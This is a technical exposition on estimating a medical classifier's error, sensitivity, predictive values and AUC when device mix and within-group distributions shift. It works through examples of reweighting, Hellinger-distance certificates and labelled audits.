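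*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) compared standard training with group DRO on the features that all groups shared. In a national health survey, where the groups depended on how much of the assessment people had completed, worst-group accuracy was 65.0% with standard training and 66.5% with group DRO. In heart-disease data from four hospitals, it was 64.4% and 65.9%. These gains are much smaller than those on image benchmarks, and the paper does not test whether they could be due to chance.

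Using more information helped the hospitals more than group DRO did. When each hospital trained its own model on all the features it recorded, worst-group accuracy was 74.8%. In the health survey, though, separate models reached 60.8%, which was worse than a shared model did.

Konti and colleagues also propose subtracting an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from each group's loss, so that training focuses on groups that can still improve. The estimate is unreliable for small groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, allowing for uncertainty lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, so subtracting it is close to making no adjustment.

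Small groups also make it hard to tell whether training has helped. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on scans from four centres. Their version of group DRO adds a penalty meant to keep one group from taking nearly all the weight. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct. The average F1 across centres was 0.804 with standard weighted training and 0.835 with their method, but the worst centre scored 0.489 with both.

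That centre had 45 validation scans without COVID-19 and none with it. Its score averages the F1 scores for the two labels, and the F1 score for COVID-19 cannot exceed zero when there are no COVID-19 cases. The makeup of the test data therefore limited the worst-group score to about 0.5, whatever the training method.

In a second task, the researchers divided lung diagnoses by sex. The training data contained only five scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma. The F1 score for this group ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 across five penalty strengths, with no steady trend. The highest value came from the setting that also had the best average score on the validation data, so it probably overstates performance on new patients.

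When training methods bring little improvement, Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data from the affected groups or finding features that make the outcome easier to predict. The groups do not need to be equally large in the training data. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of different training mixes in a simplified model with four groups. Equal shares gave 92.1% accuracy on a balanced test set, but a tenth of all the mixes they examined reached at least 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced. In experiments on images and text, some unbalanced mixes also did about as well as balanced ones. A hospital could therefore add type C training cases in stages and measure the group error rates after each stage, without first collecting as many cases from type C as from type A.

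## False negatives, predictive value and AUC when proportions change

The error rate counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally, but a miss is usually worse for a hospital that uses the classifier to find sick patients. Measures that separate the two errors need different weights when the mix of devices changes.

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. As before, type C has a *prevalence* (the share of cases with the disease) of 20% and a sensitivity of 60%. Suppose that prevalence is 5% on type A and 10% on type B, and that sensitivity is 90% and 80%. The source data then look like this:

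| Device type | Prevalence | Diseased | Missed | Sensitivity | Healthy | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 120 | 12 | 90% | 2,280 | 84 | 96.3% |
| B | 10% | 120 | 24 | 80% | 1,080 | 72 | 93.3% |
| C | 20% | 80 | 32 | 60% | 320 | 48 | 85.0% |
| All | 8% | 320 | 68 | 78.8% | 3,680 | 204 | 94.5% |

On each device, the missed cases and false alarms add up to the errors in the original table.

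### The weights for each measure

The error rate is an average over all cases, so group proportions are the right weights for combining group error rates. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, point out that the same holds for the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, and the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

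Sensitivity averages over diseased cases only, so each group counts in proportion to its share of those. If d_g is the prevalence in group g, this share is

π_g = q_g d_g / Σ q_h d_h

where the sum runs over all groups h. With t_g as the sensitivity in group g, the target sensitivity is

Σ π_g t_g = Σ q_g d_g t_g / Σ q_g d_g

Under subpopulation shift, each group keeps its source prevalence, so we can use the source figures for d_g. (If prevalence changes inside a group, these weights are wrong.)

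In the example, the 2,000 deployment cases should include 40 diseased patients on type A, 50 on type B and 140 on type C. Type C accounts for 35% of all cases but 61% of the diseased ones. The classifier detects 36, 40 and 84 of these diseased patients, respectively, or 160 out of 230, so its sensitivity is 69.6%. Weighting the three sensitivities by the group proportions instead gives 77.0%, which understates the fall from 78.8% by four-fifths. That shortcut is safe only when the groups have the same prevalence or the same sensitivity.

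The other measures follow the same pattern. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, and *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that don't.

| Measure | Cases it averages over | Weights in deployment (A / B / C) | Source | Target | Weighted by group proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | all | 40 / 25 / 35 | 6.8% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
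| Sensitivity | diseased | 17 / 22 / 61 | 78.8% | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Specificity | healthy | 43 / 25 / 32 | 94.5% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| PPV | flagged | 21 / 23 / 56 | 55.3% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| NPV | unflagged | 43 / 25 / 31 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.5% |

The shortcut causes little error in specificity here, because most cases are healthy and each group's share of healthy cases is close to its share of all cases.

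The mistake arises only when someone averages rates that have already been calculated. Weighting each source case by q_g/p_g before counting gives the right answer. The 320 diseased source cases then count as 460, of which the classifier detects 320, so the sensitivity is again 320/460, or 69.6%. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, derive the same kind of ratio with weights that depend on each patient's features. They also combine the weights with a model of disease risk. The resulting estimator approaches the true sensitivity as the data grow if either the weights or the risk model is correct.

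Weighted counts also give the F1 score, which is twice the number of diseased cases caught, divided by the sum of twice the cases caught, the misses and the false alarms. In the example it falls from 64.9% to 60.2%. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested reweighting on a program that predicts which customers of a music service will leave. When they raised the share of less active customers, the reweighted F1 score was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 when they assumed no change. When they instead simulated a data fault that set half the customers' activity to zero, the average error was 0.16 with reweighting and 0.09 when they assumed no change.

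A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between subgroups of patients, for example with the severity of the disease. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces this observation to a 1978 report by Ransohoff and Feinstein. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test moved to a population with less disease will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity. In the running example, sensitivity moves in the opposite direction, because the classifier misses the largest share of disease on the device with the most disease. The direction of the change therefore has to be worked out from the group-wise error rates.

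### Lower limits on sensitivity

As with worst-group error, target sensitivity cannot be worse than that of the worst group, 60% here, because the weights π_g are again shares that add up to 1. This limit still holds if prevalence changes within a group, as long as each group's sensitivity stays the same. It also needs a margin for sampling error.

If the hospital can limit the mix of cases, the lower bound on sensitivity can be higher. The earlier purchasing plans, for example, keep type A at 30–60% of cases, type B at 20–35% and type C at 10–40%. Sensitivity is below x exactly when Σ q_g d_g (t_g − x) is negative. This sum is linear in the proportions q_g, so the earlier procedure for filling the groups still works, but it now starts with the group with the lowest d_g (t_g − x).

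With x at the current 69.6%, the values are 0.0102 for type A, 0.0104 for type B and −0.0191 for type C. Type C gets its maximum of 40% and the rest goes to type A, which makes the mix 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, with a sensitivity of 68.3%. Repeating the calculation with x at 68.3% gives the same mix, so no allowed mix has a lower sensitivity.

The highest overall error came from a different mix, with 30% each from types A and B. The classifier is more likely to misclassify a type B case than a type A case, but disease is also twice as common in type B, and the classifier detects 80% of those diseased patients. A hospital that checks only the mix with the highest error can therefore miss the one with the lowest sensitivity, although the two sensitivities differ by only 0.1 points here.

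### Predictive values

The hospital can weight the PPVs without estimating prevalence, because it can count how many flagged cases come from each device. In the source, the classifier flagged 8% of type A cases, 14% of type B and 24% of type C. The same rates in deployment would produce 64, 70 and 168 flagged cases. The source PPVs of 56.3%, 57.1% and 50.0%, weighted by these counts, average 53.0%.

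Bayes' rule gives the right PPV when applied to each device separately. A common alternative treats the caseload as a single group and applies the rule to the overall figures. Prevalence rises from 8% to 11.5% in deployment, so with the source sensitivity and specificity held fixed, this method predicts that PPV will rise from 55.3% to 64.9%. PPV actually falls, because the overall sensitivity and specificity both fall as type C becomes more common.

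*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) provides code for this kind of forecast under three assumptions. The first keeps the predictive values fixed, the second keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed, and the third multiplies the odds of each component in a simple causal model of the disease by a common factor. For the pooled figures in the example, these assumptions give PPVs of 55.3%, 64.9% and 62.2%, respectively. All three are above the true 53.0% because none accounts for the device.

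The lowest group PPV, 50%, is also a lower limit for every mix of groups. This limit is more fragile than the one on sensitivity because, as Asiaee and Aryan show, a group's PPV changes with its prevalence even if its sensitivity and specificity don't. If prevalence on type C fell from 20% to 10%, its PPV would fall from 50% to 31%.

### Why AUC is not an average of group AUCs

Many classifiers give each case a score and flag the cases above a threshold. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. Here it is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) separates measures that can be calculated for a single case from those that cannot. AUC is in the second group because it compares a diseased case with a healthy one.

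The two cases in a pair may come from different groups. Let ν_j be group j's share of the healthy cases, q_j (1 − d_j) / Σ q_h (1 − d_h), and let AUC_ij be the probability that a diseased case from group i outscores a healthy case from group j. The diseased case comes from group i with probability π_i and the healthy one from group j with probability ν_j, independently. Adding over all combinations gives

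AUC = Σ_i Σ_j π_i ν_j AUC_ij

Only the terms with i = j are the groups' own AUCs. Kallus and Zhou (2019) had already published this decomposition in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* when Sudjianto and Liu presented it as the first formal one of its kind.

In the running example, the 230 diseased and 1,770 healthy deployment cases form 407,100 pairs. Only 32% of these compare two cases from the same type of device, so the group AUCs contain no information about the other 68%.

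In an extreme case, a classifier could rank patients perfectly on each device, so that all three group AUCs are 1, but give every type C case a higher score than any case from types A and B. It would then rank healthy type C patients above diseased patients on the other devices. These misranked pairs make up 6.5% of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient in the source and 12.4% in deployment, so the overall AUC falls from 0.935 to 0.876, while any weighted average of the group AUCs stays at 1.

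Cross-group comparisons can be much less accurate than within-group ones in real data too. Kallus and Zhou trained a score on records of defendants assessed with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Higher scores meant that a defendant was less likely to reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among White defendants. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a White defendant who committed a violent offence only 60.4% of the time, while a White defendant who did not reoffend outscored a Black defendant who committed a violent offence 81.3% of the time.

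The overall AUC can also exceed the AUC within groups. *ROCnReg* (2020), a paper on software for ROC analysis, uses body mass index to detect risk factors for cardiovascular disease. The AUC was 0.656 after adjustment for age and gender, and the unadjusted curve lay well above the adjusted one. A likely reason is that older people tend to have both a higher index and more risk factors, so the index easily ranks an older person with risk factors above a younger person without them. The AUC of such a score would drop in a clinic that sees only one age group.

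The overall AUC can therefore fall below the lowest group AUC, but not below the lowest AUC_ij over all pairs of groups, because the weights π_i ν_j are non-negative and add up to 1.

The numbers of diseased cases caught and missed, and of healthy cases flagged and unflagged, in each group are enough to recompute sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values for a new mix. Recomputing AUC requires either every AUC_ij value and each group's prevalence, or the score, label and group of every source case. Three devices need nine AUC_ij values, but 120 combinations of device, age and hospital would need 14,400, so storing the scores is simpler. Stored scores also let the hospital test other thresholds later. If a manufacturer can't share individual scores, it can supply histograms of the scores of diseased and healthy cases in each group, with bins narrow enough that few pairs are tied.

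Cheng and colleagues allow prevalence to change with a variable such as age, and they rebuild the ROC curve from unlabelled target cases. They count each case as partly diseased and partly healthy, according to its estimated probability of disease.

### Monitoring accuracy when missed cases are the main harm

A program that never flagged anyone would have an error rate equal to the prevalence, which is 8% in the source and 11.5% in deployment. The real classifier's error rates are 6.8% and 10.6%. An alarm set at the hospital's 12% error tolerance would therefore not go off for a program that misses every diseased patient. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about rare conditions in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* and recommend estimating sensitivity when missed lesions matter most.

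Accuracy can improve while the classifier misses more patients. Suppose raising the threshold on type C cuts its false-alarm rate from 15% to 5% and its sensitivity from 60% to 40%. The overall target error falls from 10.6% to 9.2%, but the number of missed patients rises from 70 to 98.

AUC is a poor replacement for accuracy when proportions change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that AUC in effect averages accuracy over a range of prevalences that the model's scores determine, and that it cannot weight misses more heavily than false alarms.

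A better quantity to track is the number of missed patients per 1,000 cases. This is an average over all cases, with each miss scored 1 and every other case 0, so the right weights are the ordinary group proportions. The source rates are 5 per 1,000 on type A, 20 on type B and 80 on type C. The average rises from 17 in the source to 35 in deployment, so misses roughly double while the error rate rises by slightly more than half. The confidence limits and the bounds over uncertain mixes apply with these rates in place of the error rates, and the upper limit for any mix is 80 per 1,000.

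This number depends on both the classifier's sensitivity and the prevalence of disease. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* emphasises that, at any given sensitivity, prevalence determines how many cases a test misses. If sensitivity had stayed at 78.8%, the higher prevalence alone would have raised the number of misses from 17 to 24 per 1,000. The remaining 11 come from the lower sensitivity. A hospital that wants to judge the classifier as well as the harm should report both sensitivity and the number of misses per 1,000.

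If false alarms matter too, each miss can count as, say, ten false alarms. The weighted error is still an average over all cases, and it rises from 0.22 to 0.42.

MOVAL, a tool from Li and colleagues, estimates sensitivity without groups. It adjusts the classifier's confidence separately for each label until it matches the results on labelled source data, then applies the same adjustment to unlabelled target data. They report estimation errors 43% lower than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. The method depends on the adjusted confidence remaining accurate on the target data.

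To confirm any of these estimates, a hospital needs labels for cases that the classifier did not flag, which it has less reason to follow up. One would expect about 21 missed patients among 200 unflagged cases from device type C, compared with one among 200 from type A. A hospital that samples type C more heavily must weight each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimators of sensitivity, false-alarm rate and AUC for data in which a case's chance of being labelled depends on its features.

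## When the distribution changes within groups

Suppose after deployment the classifier's error rate on type C rises from 20% to 28%, while types A and B stay at 4% and 8%. The target error is then 0.4 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.35 × 28% = 13.4%. The reweighted error is still 10.6%, because it uses the source error rates. On the 2,000 deployment cases, the classifier makes 268 mistakes instead of the expected 212, and all 56 extra mistakes are on type C.

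The worst-group limit of 20% for every mix also fails, because the error would be 28% if every case came from type C. Allowing for sampling error doesn't raise the limits enough. The union of exact binomial limits gave 13.05% for the deployment mix and 24.6% for any mix, and both are now too low. Labelling more source cases would only make the failure more certain, because the limits would converge to error rates that no longer apply.

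### What can change inside a group

Several different changes could raise type C's error rate to 28%, and they call for different repairs.

The distribution of inputs within a group can change while each input's label stays the same. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of wildlife surveillance that moves from day to night. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of sharp type C images wrong and 50% of blurry ones. Its error rate on type C is 20% if a quarter of the images are blurry and 28% if 45% are. If the data record which images are blurry, splitting type C into sharp and blurry images reduces the problem to a change in proportions, and reweighting gives the correct error rate.

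Prevalence can also change inside a group while diseased cases and healthy cases each look as they did before. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 15% on type C, its error rate there rises to 28% when prevalence rises from 20% to 52%. In a hypothetical example from Asiaee and Aryan, a hospital uses a model built on data from 2019, and by 2023 the disease has become more common in one demographic group. Their confusion-matrix calculation, described earlier, can estimate the target error here. They leave for future work the situation where diseased and healthy cases also look slightly different than before.

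A third possibility is that the same input has a different label, or a different probability of a label, after the shift. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of food stamps in the United States, where eligibility rules differ between states, so a household that qualifies in one state may not qualify in another. The same would happen in a hospital if a new guideline widened the definition of a disease. Suppose the guideline reclassified 8% of type C cases as diseased, and the classifier had correctly left all of these unflagged. The error rate on type C would rise from 20% to 28% without any change in the images.

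Finally, a fault can change the recorded inputs while the patients stay the same. If a software update garbles one type C image in five and the classifier gets 60% of the garbled images wrong, the error rate on type C is again 28%. In the customer example of Leest and colleagues, mismatched identifiers prevent a program from linking some users to their listening history, so it records zero activity for active users, just as it would if they had really lost interest.

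Reweighting overstates how many customers will leave here because it gives more weight to source customers with zero activity, who really were inactive and many of whom left. Leest and colleagues also tried *optimal transport*, which pairs each deployment record with a labelled source record and assumes that the outcome has not changed. The table adds these results, and those for both changes together, to the average errors in the F1 score given earlier.

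| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set activity to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its own assumption held, and when both changes happened, ignoring both changes gave the best estimate. Determining which row of the table applies takes more than the recorded inputs. It requires information from the data pipeline, such as a log of failed joins or outdated tables. The same information is needed to choose a repair, since a fault should be fixed in the pipeline, while a changed population may require retraining.

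These changes often occur together. Reddy and colleagues describe an unrecorded variable that influences both inputs and labels. When its distribution shifts, for example because the mix of hidden subgroups changes, the distribution of inputs, the prevalence of each label, the distribution of inputs within each label, and the relation of label to input can all change at once.

### Identical unlabelled data with different error rates

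No amount of unlabelled data can rule out a change in how labels depend on inputs. One can prove this by constructing two deployments that have the same distribution of unlabelled data but different error rates.

In deployment 1, the classifier flags 168 of the 700 type C images. 84 of the flagged images are from healthy patients, and 56 of the 532 unflagged images are from patients with the disease. That makes 140 mistakes, an error rate of 20%.

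Deployment 2 has the same 700 images, so the classifier flags the same 168, but another 56 of the unflagged patients have the disease, perhaps because a new variant doesn't show up on the image. The classifier now makes 196 mistakes, an error rate of 28%. With types A and B unchanged, the overall error is 10.6% in deployment 1 and 13.4% in deployment 2.

Anything calculated from the images, the device types and the classifier's outputs is the same in both deployments, including the classifier's average confidence, its disagreement with a second model and the result of any statistical test. If the images are random draws instead of a fixed set, they have the same distribution in both deployments, so a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in deployment 1 will detect the change in deployment 2 only 5% of the time, however large the sample.

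The argument also applies to upper bounds. A method whose upper limit is at least 28% in 95% of samples from deployment 2 must also give at least 28% in 95% of samples from deployment 1, where the true rate is 20%. The change could also affect more than 56 patients. In a third deployment with the same images, every label could be the opposite of the classifier's prediction, which would make the error rate 100%. Without an assumption about how labels relate to inputs, unlabelled target data therefore cannot support an upper bound below 100% on type C's error. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites earlier theorems on the impossibility of predicting how much a model has degraded.

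We can rule out deployment 2 by assuming either that each image has the same probability of disease as before, or that diseased and healthy patients produce the same kinds of image as before. But the unlabelled data are equally consistent with deployments in which these assumptions are false.

### Adding an allowance to each group

A bound can survive some within-group shift if each group's error rate includes an allowance for it. Let d_g be the total variation distance between the source and target distributions of inputs and labels inside group g. Then

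R_T ≤ Σ q_g min(1, R_g + d_g)

Misclassification is an event, so its probability can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. The target error rate in group g is therefore at most R_g + d_g. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this gives a limit of min(1, R_g + d_g) for each group, and averaging over the groups gives the bound.

If d_C is 0.08 and the other distances are zero, the bound is 13.4%. If all three distances are 0.05, it is 15.6%. The worst-group limit becomes the largest value of min(1, R_g + d_g), which is 25% in the second case. Replacing each observed rate with its upper limit also allows for sampling error and raises the 15.6% bound to 18.1%.

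In each example from the previous pages of calculations, type C's error rate rises to 28%, but the distance and the allowance differ:

| Change on type C | Distance d_C | Actual error rate | R_C + d_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry images rise from 25% to 45% | 0.20 | 28% | 40% |
| Prevalence rises from 20% to 52% | 0.32 | 28% | 52% |
| A guideline reclassifies 8% of cases | 0.08 | 28% | 28% |
| A fault garbles 20% of images | 0.20 | 28% | 40% |

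The allowance is exact in the guideline row because every case that changed went from right to wrong. In the other rows, the distance also counts changes that did not affect whether the classifier was right. This can make the bound useless. If a new setting made every type C image brighter than any in the source, d_C would be 1 and the bound for type C would be 100%, even if the classifier were just as accurate on the brighter images.

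### The Hellinger-distance certificate

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, use a different distance, which leads to a bound that depends on how high the error rate already is. The *Hellinger distance* H between two sets of proportions is given by

H² = 1 − Σ √(p_g q_g)

For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. The distance H is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Total variation distance lies between H² and √2 × H, so a bound on either distance gives a bound on the other.

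The distance for the whole caseload splits into parts for the groups. If H_g is the distance between the source and target distributions inside group g, then

1 − H² = Σ √(p_g q_g) (1 − H_g²)

This follows because every case belongs to exactly one group, so the integral is a sum of integrals over the groups. Within group g, each distribution's density is the group's proportion, p_g or q_g, times the density inside the group, so √(p_g q_g) factors out of that group's integral.

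In the running example, the changed proportions alone give a Hellinger distance of 0.22. If the distribution within each device type also changes by a distance of 0.1, the total is 0.24. The factor √(p_g q_g) is smallest for type C, so a change within type C adds little to the total. With the deployment proportions and a total distance of at most 0.25, the distance within type C, H_C, can be as large as 0.27 if no other type changes internally.

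A bound on each group's error comes from Weber and colleagues. For a source error rate R and a distance H, it is

target rate ≤ R + 2(1 − H²) H √(2 − H²) √(R(1 − R)) + H²(2 − H²)(1 − 2R)

The bound holds when H² is at most 1 − √R. With a 20% error rate and a distance of 0.1, the three terms are 20%, 11.2% and 1.2%, so the bound is 32.4%.

A simpler way to derive this number is to write the error rate as sin²θ, so that an error rate of 20% gives θ = 26.6°. If the distribution shifts by a Hellinger distance H, this angle can increase by at most φ, where cos φ = 1 − H². For H = 0.1, φ is 8.1°, so the error rate is at most sin²(34.7°), or 32.4%.

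With a distance of 0.1 inside every group, the bound is 11.3% for type A, 17.2% for type B and 32.4% for type C. Weighted by the deployment proportions, these average 20.2%, almost twice the reweighted error. With the H_C of 0.27 mentioned above, the bound for type C would be 56%.

Kang and colleagues note that the bound is not guaranteed to be tight for losses in general. For the error rate, though, some shift reaches it. In the 32.4% example, that shift makes every misclassified case 1.62 times as common and every correctly classified case 0.85 times as common. Real shifts are unlikely to follow the classifier's mistakes so closely, so the bound will usually be pessimistic.

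### The equal-prevalence constraint

Kang and colleagues designed the certificate to assess fairness, so it also requires every group in the target distribution to have the same *base rate*, or prevalence. A classifier can then satisfy two fairness criteria that otherwise generally conflict: equal rates of positive predictions across groups, and equal error rates across groups among cases with the same label.

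The equal-prevalence condition does not suit the running example, where prevalence differs between the device types. No distribution that meets the condition lies within a Hellinger distance of 0.053 of the source data, so the certificate gives no bound for smaller distances. For larger distances it gives a bound, but the bound does not cover a deployment in which type C patients remain sicker than the others. A hospital that only wants to limit the error should drop the condition, which the decomposition and the one-group bound do not require.

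### Experiments on six datasets

Kang and colleagues calculate two certificates, with groups defined by the true label and a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. The first allows only the proportions of these groups to change. They compute the highest possible error by convex optimisation and prove that this certificate is tight. The second also allows the distribution within each group to change. For this one, they apply the one-group bound to each group, divide the possible proportions into a grid, and take the highest result across its cells.

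The six datasets concern income, reoffending, mortality, law exams, violent crime in communities and credit risk. For each, the researchers trained a small neural network and generated 30,000 random target distributions with equal prevalence. The certificate was usually close to the highest observed errors when only proportions changed, but the gap was wider when the groups also changed internally. Random distributions may miss the worst case, so part of that gap may come from the search rather than a loose bound.

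The results for Adult, the income dataset, show how much difference within-group shift makes. The table compares the trained network with a hypothetical classifier that has the same overall error, 14.8%, in every group.

| Hellinger distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only proportions change, trained network | 18.2% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.9% | 39.7% |
| Only proportions change, equal group errors | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
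| Groups also change, trained network | 27.4% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 82.8% |
| Groups also change, equal group errors | 26.6% | 40.7% | 55.3% | 69.5% | 82.4% |

Making the group errors equal removes the whole rise in the bound when only the group proportions can change, but lowers the bound by less than a percentage point when the distributions within groups can change too. Training methods that reduce worst-group error therefore offer little protection against arbitrary changes within groups.

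The decomposition also helps little here. Applying the one-group bound to the whole dataset, with an error of 14.8% and a distance of 0.1, gives 26.1%, slightly lower than the 27.4% from the decomposition. The difference probably comes from approximations such as the grid. Splitting the distance by group is more useful when someone knows that some groups are stable, for example because their devices and patients have not changed.

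### Where the distances could come from

Both allowances require a distance that nobody can measure directly from the unlabelled data. Weber and colleagues say that unlabelled data could in principle be enough if the relation between label and input were fixed, but that estimating the Hellinger distance in practice remains largely an open problem. If the relation may change, the two deployments above show that unlabelled data cannot provide such an estimate.

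Unlabelled data can, however, show that the distance allowed for a group is too small, though not that it is large enough. If the classifier flagged 24% of type C cases in the source and flags 33% in deployment, the difference of 9 percentage points would, in a large enough sample, rule out any d_C below 0.09.

Past labels are a better guide to the allowance. A hospital with labelled cases from several earlier years can calculate how much each group's error rate changed from year to year and use the largest rise as the allowance. A manufacturer can make the same comparison across hospitals that use the same device. This measures the change in error directly, so brighter images increase the allowance only if they cause more mistakes.

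Small samples make past changes look larger than they were. With 400 type C cases a year and a constant true error rate of 20%, the difference between two years' measured error rates has a standard error of 2.8 points. Past changes also do not limit future ones. An allowance based on five years in which the error rate changed little would not cover a new disease variant or a faulty software update.

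### How much change a 12% tolerance allows

Instead of choosing a distance, a hospital can ask how much its groups would have to change before the conclusion failed. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. With a tolerance of 12% and a reweighted error of 10.6%, there is room for an increase of 1.4 percentage points in the overall error. If only group g changes, its error rate can rise by 1.4/q_g points:

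| Group that changes | Possible rise | Error rate at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.5 points | 7.5% |
| B alone | 5.6 points | 13.6% |
| C alone | 4.0 points | 24.0% |
| All three equally | 1.4 points | 5.4%, 9.4%, 21.4% |

Type A's error rate has the least room to rise, in percentage points, because type A supplies the most cases. But it would have to almost double, whereas type C's would only have to rise by a fifth.

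A 4-point rise in the error rate on type C corresponds to a total variation distance of at least 0.04 or a Hellinger distance of at least 0.034. Few people could say whether such distances are plausible. In terms of the earlier examples, the error rate would reach 24% if the share of blurry images rose from 25% to 35%, if prevalence rose from 20% to 36%, if a guideline reclassified 28 of the 700 type C cases, or if a fault garbled one image in ten. Clinicians and engineers can judge how plausible these changes are, and they may find that one of them has happened before.

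The 4-point rise is calculated as if the observed error rates and proportions were exact. Under the direct normal limit of 11.85%, which allows for sampling error in both, the error rate on type C could rise by only 0.4 points. The allowable rise also shrinks as type C becomes more common. If its share grew to 40% and the other types kept their ratio, its error rate could rise by only 1.7 points, even without allowing for sampling error.

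### Input tests inside each group

Input tests can give early warning of changes that affect the inputs, but they can't certify the error rate. They need to compare source and deployment data within each group, because a change in the mix of groups alone can set off a test on the whole caseload. In the example, the classifier flags 11.4% of source cases and would flag 15.1% of deployment cases even if nothing had changed on any device. Within type C, the expected share of flagged cases is 24% in both source and deployment data.

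With 400 source cases and 700 deployment cases from type C, the difference between the two flagged shares has a standard error of 2.7 points. A rise in prevalence to 52% would increase the flagged share to 38%, which a test would almost certainly detect. The new guideline would leave the share at 24%, and no test on the inputs could detect the change.

A positive result on a test for distribution shift doesn't show that the error has risen. Leest and colleagues note that engineers often use measures of input drift as a proxy for lost performance, although the two are only weakly correlated. With many input features and large samples, tests also detect differences that have no effect on the classifier.

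*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tries to detect only changes that increase a classifier's error, by training a second model to predict the classifier's errors. In one experiment, the classifiers predicted whether people in the American census earned more than $50,000. Each was trained on one state's data for 2014 and then tested on data from 50 other states and territories over five years, which made 250 deployment datasets. The paper concludes that the method works under natural shifts found in practice. However, it can only detect harm that leaves some trace in the inputs, because the second model's predictions will not change if the same inputs acquire different labels.

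### Small audits with new labels

A labelled audit can detect every kind of within-group shift. The hospital draws a random sample of a group's deployment cases, both flagged and unflagged, gets their true labels and counts the classifier's mistakes.

Small audits are good at finding large changes. To detect a rise on type C from 20% to 28% with a probability of 80%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, an audit needs about 170 cases. For a rise to 24%, the limit in the sensitivity analysis, it needs about 650, nearly all the type C cases in the deployment sample. (These numbers treat the source rate of 20% as exact.)

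An audit that finds no change is therefore weak evidence of stability. If 100 type C cases contain 20 mistakes, as expected, the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 27.7%. It takes about 400 cases with 80 mistakes to bring the limit below 24%.

The audit's error rate can also replace the source rate for type C in the reweighted error. The estimate then assumes that type C has stayed the same since the audit, rather than since the source data were collected. However, the estimate is less precise. With 100 audited cases and an error rate of 28%, type C contributes a standard error of 1.6 points to the target error, compared with 0.7 points from the original 400 cases.

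New labels can also help identify the cause. If sensitivity and the false-alarm rate on type C match the source but prevalence has risen, splitting the group by label corrects the estimate. If the classifier does worse on images that look the same as before, the relation between label and input may have changed. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for shifts in inputs, labels, inputs given the label, and labels given the input, with statistics for comparing their sizes. Running the tests that use labels separately for each device type would require many more labels than counting errors.

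*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* uses case studies of predicting employment from census data to link the cause of a performance drop to its remedy. Depending on the shift, it may help to reweight the existing data, record a missing variable, or collect new data from the target population. The choice affects a hospital's budget, since reweighting costs almost nothing and new labels may require months of follow-up.

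### How common within-group shift is

Much of the evidence comes from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets using 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in how labels depend on inputs were the most common kind of shift, although earlier benchmarks had implicitly focused on changes in the inputs.

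When the groups are defined by the classifier's own inputs, such as age or sex, a change in the probability of a label given the input means that the distribution has changed within at least one group. Reweighting the old group error rates may then give the wrong overall error. If the distribution within every group had stayed the same, a change in the group proportions would have left each input's label probabilities unchanged. This reasoning does not apply when the group is recorded separately from the inputs, as in the two-hospital example at the beginning.

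Later work supports the finding for tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) examined 7,650 shifts between places in three American census datasets. It says the relation between inputs and labels often changes in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden causes that affect both inputs and labels. Reddy and colleagues also report that such hidden causes are common in real tabular benchmarks.

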